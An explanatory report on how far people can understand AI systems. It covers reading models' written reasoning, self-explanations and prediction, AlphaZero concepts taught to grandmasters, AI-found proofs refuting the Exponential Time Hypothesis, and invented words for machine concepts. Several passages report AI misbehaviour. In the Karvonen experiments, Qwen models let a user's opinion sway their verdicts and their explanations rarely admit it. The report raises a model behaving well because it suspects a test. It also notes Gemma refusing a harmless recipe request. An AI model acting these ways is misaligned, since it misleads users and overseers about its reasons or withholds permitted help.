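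They first had to find the real dependencies. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics. The researchers split the reasoning into sentences and then did the following:

1. They picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the rest of the text in place.
2. They had the model continue from the shortened text and kept the first sentence it wrote.
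3. Another language model rated how similar this sentence was in meaning to the original target, on a scale up to 10. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a dependence and 8 or higher as none. The researchers did not use the cases in between.

If *q* is the problem, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, and M gives the next sentence the model writes, then the target depends on sentence *s*꜀ when

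M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀),

where ≉ stands for a difference in meaning. The models always chose the most probable next word, so a change could not be due to random choice. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written that sentence again.

Levy and colleagues recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who each answered 50 questions. Each question showed an arithmetic problem and the model's reasoning up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a clue, readers also saw the opening words of the sentence the model wrote when that marked sentence was missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

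On average, readers chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best reader scored 48 per cent and the worst 12. Scientific background, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

Agreement among readers was not much of a guide to the right answer either. The most popular choice was right on 40 per cent of the 50 questions, somewhat better than readers did individually. It was no more accurate on the half of the questions where at least 50 per cent of readers chose the same sentence.

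### The sprinting problem

One of the problems concerns James, who runs three sprints three times a week, each of 60 metres. The question is how far he runs in a week, and the answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. After a few sentences of reasoning, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to say which of these sentences led it to write that:

| Marked sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
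| B | Repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | Suggests starting with the components of the problem |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres. Without C, the model doesn't state the length of a sprint and instead begins a sentence about what it should find first. Without B, it still writes that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because the number is also in the problem.

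The answer to another question is even harder to guess. The model calculates the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is cheaper. It gets 64 dollars, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Readers most often attributed this doubt to the sentence that calculates the reduced price. According to the deletion test, it depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers removed that sentence, the model went straight on to state the total.

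People skip such phrases as filler, so few readers would have guessed that here they affected whether the model paused to check its work.

### Whether deletion measures the right thing

The sprinting problem also shows that the deletion test can miss a sentence the model used if the same information appears elsewhere. The model could have found the 60 in the problem without sentence B, but it may still have taken it from B. A reader who chose B was wrong about what would happen without the sentence, but perhaps right about where the number came from.

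Deleting a sentence can also exaggerate how much a later one depends on it. If the model gives one word a 51 per cent chance of starting the next sentence and another word 49 per cent, deleting almost any earlier sentence could change which word it picks, because it always takes the more probable one. The test would then count a dependence that no reader could reasonably have foreseen.

Du and colleagues measure importance in a different way, without cutting anything out of the text. They have the model finish its reasoning 50 times from the point just before a step, and 50 times from the point just after it. They then compare how often it reaches the same final answer:

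A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of the model's final answer given the text *s* so far, and Q is the probability once the model has added step *a*. The difference, A, is called the step's advantage. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake, which look equally important on the page. The first was about its setup of the problem, and the probability of its final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of a particular point, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

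Du and colleagues point out that this measure also has a limitation. If a model always works out a necessary intermediate result, writing it down doesn't make the answer any more likely, so the step scores zero even though the answer needs it. Deletion and advantage measure different things about a text, and neither captures everything people mean when they say that one step led to another.

Advantage helps put the 29 per cent in context. Du and colleagues found fewer steps that changed the probability of the answer on easy problems, and GSM8K was among the easiest sets they tried. The models in the reader test solved all their problems correctly, so James's total would probably have been 540 whichever sentence was missing. Readers failed to predict how the text would continue, which for most users is less serious than failing to predict the answer.

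Harder problems don't seem to make the important steps easier to spot, however. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered in reasoning about school and competition mathematics. Fewer than one step in 40 did. The best model beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Other models, trained by the researchers for the task, did much better when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the better ones rated most important really were, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent when the answer was right. A good mathematician might do better than these models, but nobody has shown this.

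The reader test has other limits. Readers averaged 29 per cent, but they scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9 per cent, worse than guessing, on Qwen's. A different pair of models could have given a noticeably different average, and both of these are now well behind the best. The test also didn't include reasoning written by people for comparison. If we could rewind a student who was thinking aloud and remove one "let's see", readers might be just as bad at predicting what the student would say next. Levy and colleagues would need that comparison to support their conclusion that these models are "a new kind of language-users".

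Other studies suggest that readers struggle with these texts in more ordinary ways. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people checking a model's reasoning for errors complained that it was too long and repetitive. Some looked first at the plan, others at the key results. Several couldn't connect conclusions to premises once the model started correcting itself. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that readers found DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it or explanations written afterwards. They also thought the raw text had more gaps, even though a summary leaves out more.

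### Notes that only the model has to understand

A text can be essential to an answer and still be a poor explanation of it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a whiteboard analogy. A person has to solve a problem on the board, but their memory is wiped every ten seconds. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and they might use abbreviations that only they understand. A language model is in a similar position, because the text so far is the only thing that carries information from one word to the next.

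Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number follows from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The 42, for example, is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that uses this rule has to write down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it can get to 42, so every number on its list matters. But nobody could work out the rule from the list alone. Another program might multiply the latest number by 2(2n − 1)/(n + 1), which gives 14 × 18/6 = 42, and its list would look the same. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the list back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and would work just as well.

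The analogy shows what is possible, but real models may be easier to read than the third program because they learned to write from human text, in which words mostly have their usual meanings. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for hard problems, but less so for simple ones that the model could have answered without writing anything.

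### Explanations and people's predictions

Someone who cannot tell how a model reached its answer may still be able to predict what it will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed question. For instance, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification of its answer.

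Volunteers predicted the model correctly 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference chance could easily produce, and Hong and Roth give no significance test. The volunteers' confidence that they could predict the model rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The volunteers' comments show why the effect was so uneven. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One volunteer read that American schools offer free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer to a question about who is guaranteed a lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned, and sometimes they made predictions worse. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more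 dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth also used language models as judges, and explanations seemed to help them much more than the volunteers. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. On one set of questions, explanations raised one judge's score from 41 to 68 per cent, mainly because it guessed 93 per cent of the time instead of 56. Its guesses were right about 73 per cent of the time with or without explanations.

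### A better result with models as predictors

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a clearer benefit in a larger experiment. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A predictor then had to say what the model would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The predictors were five language models, and no people took part.

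Because some cases are easy to predict without help, Mayne and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations provide. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to about 82 per cent. That is a gain of about 9.5 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

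The benefit of explanations depended on the predictor and the type of case. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. On moral dilemmas, the average NSG was just 6 per cent, and explanations from Google's Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, so anyone relying on the principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to a wrong answer.

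The full reasoning of the Qwen 3 models is visible, so Mayne and colleagues could compare it with the explanations the models wrote for users. The explanations were consistently more useful to the predictors. They averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the reasoning, and the models wrote them specifically to say which factors mattered. A user who wants to know what a model will decide about the next patient may therefore do better with the short explanation, even though the model wrote the longer text to reach its answer.

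### Helpful without being faithful

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model. That is closer to what this report calls simulatability, and one of their experiments shows why it is useful to distinguish faithfulness from simulatability. They replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first model's computation, so its explanation could only be a sensible guess at the first model's reasons. Yet the borrowed explanations were nearly as useful for predicting the first model. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 31.7 per cent with borrowed explanations and 35.9 per cent with their own. For the Claude models, it was 28.0 per cent and 30.2 per cent.

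So around nine tenths of the benefit required no knowledge of how the model had reached its answer. If a model says that a 45-year-old with normal blood pressure has no heart disease, any informed outsider would point to the age and the blood pressure. Those factors help people predict the model's next decision whether or not they describe how it reached this one. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining few points as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders do not. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar advantage by training pairs of models on identical data about one of them. The model described in the data predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it.

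This also explains why readers can do so badly with written reasoning while predictors benefit from explanations. Levy and colleagues asked readers which sentence in a text had led to another, which depends on how the model produced the text. The predictors only had to know which facts about a patient would change the decision. A short statement of those facts can be very useful for prediction even if it reveals nothing about how the model produced its output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) accordingly treats an explanation's usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility as separate qualities.

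Sensible guesses are most likely to fail when something no one would think of influences a model. Karvonen and colleagues searched for such cases in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 out of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although its result could be higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and ran the model again, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which identified the names as the cause.

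Asking the model to explain its answer is a much weaker test. In another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, two Qwen models judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. When that opinion had changed the verdict, about 1 per cent of the smaller model's explanations mentioned it, and none of the larger model's did. Training on thousands of investigated cases raised the larger model's figure to 61 per cent, but its explanations then also named the user's opinion as an influence in 31 per cent of the cases where it had made no difference. On other kinds of behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

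A user who suspects that their opinion swayed a chatbot can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning that opinion. Karvonen and colleagues note that explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, such as when trying to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. In those cases, it is also hard to check whether the explanation is true.

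## What experts learned from AlphaZero and from proofs found by AI

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, higher than professionals would normally play there. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the game. Experts came to regard the move as brilliant, but at first they could not explain it.

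AlphaGo did not explain its moves, so anything people learned from move 37 came from studying the game afterwards. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lacked, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

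AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to try out promising sequences of moves, and then picks a move. Training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network plays better games, which provide better data for the next round of training.

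Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, its knowledge overlaps a great deal with ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could identify many familiar chess concepts in its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for the knowledge that does not overlap with ours. AlphaZero could not describe this knowledge because it produces moves, not sentences.

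### Concepts as directions

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, that is, a list of numbers *v* as long as the activation itself. To find one, they compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers in some position with a line it considered and rejected. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

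Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the activations at one step are (3, 1, 2) for the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) for the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the inequality because it gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the other, while (0, 0, 1) gives 2 and 4 and so doesn't satisfy it. When AlphaZero is avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

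Many directions satisfy the inequalities. The method picks the nonzero one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave only a few entries that matter.

The researchers tried the approach on themes that chess players already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that about ten examples were often enough to find the direction for a particular piece. When the researchers steered AlphaZero with the direction for a strategic theme, its network solved more puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these directions affect the program's choices.

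### Filtering out what people already know

Most directions found this way are useless to a grandmaster, because they may represent something every club player knows or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 Elo points higher than the other, disagreed about the best move. The differences between the two versions come from what the program learned late in training, which is probably not elementary.

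They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In one late layer, the human games spanned 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's 8,269, although the positions themselves were no more varied. They then tried to rebuild each candidate concept from a limited number of directions, taken once from the human games and once from AlphaZero's:

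novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they allowed.

This test is better at measuring novelty in play than novelty to people. The candidates came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which gives directions from those games an advantage. AlphaZero may also reach kinds of position that grandmasters avoid for good reasons, and a grandmaster might understand such a position without ever having played it.

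The researchers also filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. The student was a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it on some positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on others. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Brief training on one concept could bring the student to a level that would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training.

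Filtering for teachability, together with the choice of student, eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Filtering for novelty removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand. The grandmasters therefore saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, so their results cannot show whether people could learn what AlphaZero knows in general.

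Many of the rejected directions were probably noise or already known, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us. A concept that a half-trained network failed to learn might also be easy for a person, who brings different experience to it, but nobody tried teaching the rejected concepts to people.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage:

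1. The grandmaster looked at unfamiliar positions and chose a move in each. This gave a baseline.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again, now with the continuation that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster chose moves in new positions that exemplified the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. They had no words for them anyway, so they taught by example, as chess trainers often do. (Whether people should invent words for such concepts is a separate proposal.)

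| Player (anonymous) | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They already got a quarter right at the start, so these supposedly superhuman ideas were not wholly foreign to them.

### A bishop that moves twice

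In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero put it further up the board, on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

This loses no time, because each side has made one extra move. The board is as it would have been if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn has advanced and cannot go back. That pawn used to help shelter the square Black's king is heading for.

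The difference becomes decisive later in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated. White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players normally do this only to win something back at once, but here White keeps bringing out pieces because Black's king will be in trouble for a long time. The sacrifice leaves White better off with the pawn on its new square but loses with the pawn on its old one.

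Strong players have long known how to provoke a weakening pawn move, but Schut and colleagues think combining this with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice may be new. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the advanced pawn also gives White a target for an attack. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

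### How far the scores can be trusted

All four players improved, but there were so few puzzles that one lucky guess would change a player's score by about 8 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the training had made no difference, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would still be rises in about one in 18 such studies.

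Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls with this average would give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group for the grandmasters. When the student was a network, the researchers also trained it on random positions, so they could separate what it had learned about a concept from general improvement. Anyone who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions will start looking for surprising moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. They reply that world-class players look for such moves all the time. That is plausible, but a better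 design could have settled it. Each grandmaster could have trained on one set of concepts and been tested on both those and others, so that only a larger gain on the trained concepts would count as evidence of learning them.

Some evidence suggests, though, that the scores understate what the players learned. After training, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. Perhaps they had learned to see the idea but did not yet trust it.

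The paper fairly calls itself a proof of concept. Its results make it likely that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's internal representations in a few hours of study, but it is less clear what the players learned.

### Grasping a concept or copying a style

Nobody could have done well in the last stage by memorising moves, because the positions were new. But the concept applied in every test position, so a player who had merely learned to distrust the natural move would have gained points without understanding the concept. To rule this out, the researchers could have tested whether players recognised when the concept did not apply, by including similar positions such as one where provoking the pawn achieves nothing and the bishop should go straight to e3.

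The players may instead have learned AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the number of pieces it has and more to space and the activity of its pieces. It also switches readily between the two sides of the board and doesn't rush to win. A grandmaster might pick up this style from almost any selection of its games.

It is also hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Schut and colleagues admit that this may not be obvious even in their leading example. They drew a graph linking that concept to familiar ones and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but many chess plans involve both.

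The failures show that a player can understand an idea without being able to use it. In one position, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any training and could describe the plan behind it, to gain space instead of winning back a lost pawn. In a new position after training, space again mattered more than material. AlphaZero pushed a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could then keep the extra material.

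The study measured what research on written explanations calls simulatability, since an answer was correct if it predicted AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters became better at predicting the program. Their comments on individual positions go further and give sound chess reasons, such as that the pawn matters because of the king behind it. That may well be enough for a chess player. Grandmasters recognise a great deal in human play that they would struggle to define, and we don't usually conclude that they are merely imitating one another.

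### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Mathematicians might seem to have an easier task than chess players in understanding AI, because a proof includes a written justification. Several proofs found by AI in 2026 tested whether the task is in fact easier.

One of them concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a panel of *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in the position named. The task is to find out whether any setting of the panel satisfies all the rules. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each new switch doubles the number. People had found faster methods than trying every setting, but the work still grew exponentially with *n*.

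In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some number c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assume this proposal, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

OpenAI's refutation is a method whose number of steps, apart from a comparatively small factor, is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves C · log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So however small c is, the exponent eventually drops below cn, and the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, sets out the result and notes that Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

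Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the method tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation will not help anyone solve a puzzle faster, and its value lies in what people now know and might come to understand.

### Certain, and still unreadable

OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. This removes reasonable doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Szeider did so and found the statement correct, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

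The proof was much harder to read than to check. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He, Paturi and the computer scientist Ryan Williams helped prepare a clearer one before publication, and the group plans to write a proof that people can follow in full.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were quicker, and had posted their own proofs by the time Fortnow wrote, two days after the announcement. They aimed for simplicity and did not try to match the best bound, and Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, drew attention to another simplified refutation. In this case, experts soon overcame much of the original proof's obscurity by giving up some precision they did not need.

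### What mathematicians want from a proof

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' purpose is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its 1976 proof used a computer to check a large number of cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which a long list of successful checks did not explain. He thought doubts about whether it was true had little to do with the controversy.

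Readers can also check a human proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that his adviser asked him in 1985 to read a difficult manuscript by Johan Håstad. He worked through it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Fortnow tells the story in response to complaints that OpenAI's papers were badly written. He points out that early versions of human proofs are often bad too, and that he gave up on the proofs of some famous theorems and takes them on trust.

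Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes seeing an AI solve a problem he had worked on himself. The problem is to determine how quickly the chance of winning every copy of a game falls as separated players who share quantum particles play more copies at once. Yuen had proved a weaker result in 2016 and always meant to return to the stronger one. OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped. He thought he might manage to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it might prove. He writes that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding."

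Two other sources didn't help him much. OpenAI supplied a document describing the model's reasoning, but it contained an unexplained leap of intuition at the decisive point. He also spent about an hour asking ChatGPT for the wider context and found its mix of jargon from several fields frustrating. These were his first impressions, within days of the result, and he expected understanding to come with time.

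A proof found by AI can be verified within a day, while people still have to work out what it teaches. The October announcement also included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in a small space. According to OpenAI's own account, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models found the proof on 18 October, and it was formalized in Lean the next day. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company then handed its new results to experts whom it called "shepherds".

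Whether that work is worth doing depends partly on what understanding is for. Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason in *The Mathocalypse*, written after OpenAI had released hundreds of earlier results. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in those papers, they would use them to do many new things, some with practical value, unless people were happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. In that case, only Thurston's argument would still hold, because he counted human understanding as the goal. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whose view is closer to Thurston's, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding mathematics.

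It is not obvious what a reader has to add to a checked proof to understand it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests looking at software, since a Lean proof is in effect a program. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he studied programmers who thought aloud while maintaining code they had to understand. The comparison is useful because a programmer can follow every instruction in a piece of code without knowing what the code is for, and is then unable to change it safely. Yuen similarly asked what the central step in OpenAI's proof was for and where else it would work.

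### The proof and the system that found it

If Yuen gets his answers and every complexity theorist masters O'Donnell's version of the refutation, they will know why the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false but almost nothing about how OpenAI's model found that out.

A proof justifies a theorem equally well whoever or whatever produced it. It need not record the failed attempts or why the successful idea seemed worth trying, and human mathematicians usually leave these out of their papers too. But a mathematician's colleagues can ask about them, and share enough of the same training to understand the answer. Yuen had only the reasoning document and the chatbot, and readers of a model's written reasoning are poor at judging which steps led to which.

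Mastering the proof would not help anyone predict the model either, because the proof does not show which conjecture the model could settle next or what kinds of mistake it makes when no proof checker catches them. Rewriting the proof for human readers may even leave them knowing less about the model, because each simplification replaces something the model did with something a person finds natural. The grandmasters' puzzles, by contrast, came from AlphaZero's own activations, so a player who learned from them learned at least a little about AlphaZero, but no proof checker could confirm that the player had understood the idea correctly.

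## Inventing words for machine concepts

Chess players have names for familiar ideas such as forks and pins, but the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had no names for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words both for what people find inside AI systems and for explaining human ideas to those systems. They see understanding AI as a communication problem, which should get easier once people and AI systems have shared words for the same ideas.

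### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim picture two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have and one for those machines have. They assume without argument that many concepts lie outside the overlap. AlphaGo's move 37, for instance, may have come from a pattern that only the machine had. Concepts that seem shared may also differ. For example, a language model's notion of high-quality code need not match a programmer's.

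Anyone inventing a word for a machine concept has to choose how much detail it should convey. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. A complete record of a network's computation is likewise too detailed, and the remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague for a player to work out which move to choose. In ordinary language, people find a middle level by trial and error, dropping words they never need and words that convey nothing. "Doomscrolling" survived because it names something specific that many people wanted to mention.

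New words may also keep researchers from reading human concepts into machines. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentimentₘ", with m for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. This is a sensible habit, but it only helps while people notice the m.

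### How to train a new word

A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The network receives this list whenever the word appears in a text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add one embedding and leave the rest of the model alone:

1. They add a new word to the vocabulary, with the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
2. They put the new word into ordinary requests. They pair each request with a preferred answer, which exemplifies the concept, and a rejected answer, which doesn't.
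3. They adjust the new embedding, *e*, to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.
4. They use the word in new requests, combined with ordinary words.

Step 3 looks for the embedding that gives the lowest average loss:

min over *e* of E[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)]

Here *x* is a request containing the new word, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. The loss L is a variant of direct preference optimisation. The standard version only compares the two answers, and in early trials it made both less likely, until the model's text became incoherent. The researchers therefore added a term that rewards making the preferred answer more likely.

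Because the other weights stay fixed, anyone who leaves the new word out of a request is using exactly the original model.

### Length, variety and good answers

The first experiments used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. One new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". The researchers trained the word on 700 requests, using answers of the right length from a larger model as the preferred responses. On the test requests, Gemma never met the length requirement without the new word, but met it much more often with the word. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, Gemma fell 344 words short without the new word. With it, Gemma wrote a recipe of the right length, partly by adding a troubleshooting section and a list of fruits to mix in.

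The researchers tested a second word, used to request variety, by having Gemma repeatedly guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time, because 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the new word, Gemma almost always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

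Both of these words teach the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model, the researchers had Gemma write seven answers to each of 50 requests and score them from 1 to 5. They then trained a word, "goodₘ", using the highest-scoring answers as the preferred ones and the lowest-scoring as the rejected ones. A request for an "extremely goodₘ" tiramisu recipe produced an effusive one, while a request for an "extremely not goodₘ" recipe produced a refusal to provide anything unsafe. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely goodₘ" answers 3.8 and the "extremely not goodₘ" answers 3.2.

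The result is modest. Gemma tends to give answers a 4, so the gap may come mostly from the refusals, which it often scored lowest. The ordinary word "good" might have worked as well as the new one. The experiment shows that Gemma rates effusive writing highly and marks down refusals, which is easy to say in English.

### Asking a model what its new word means

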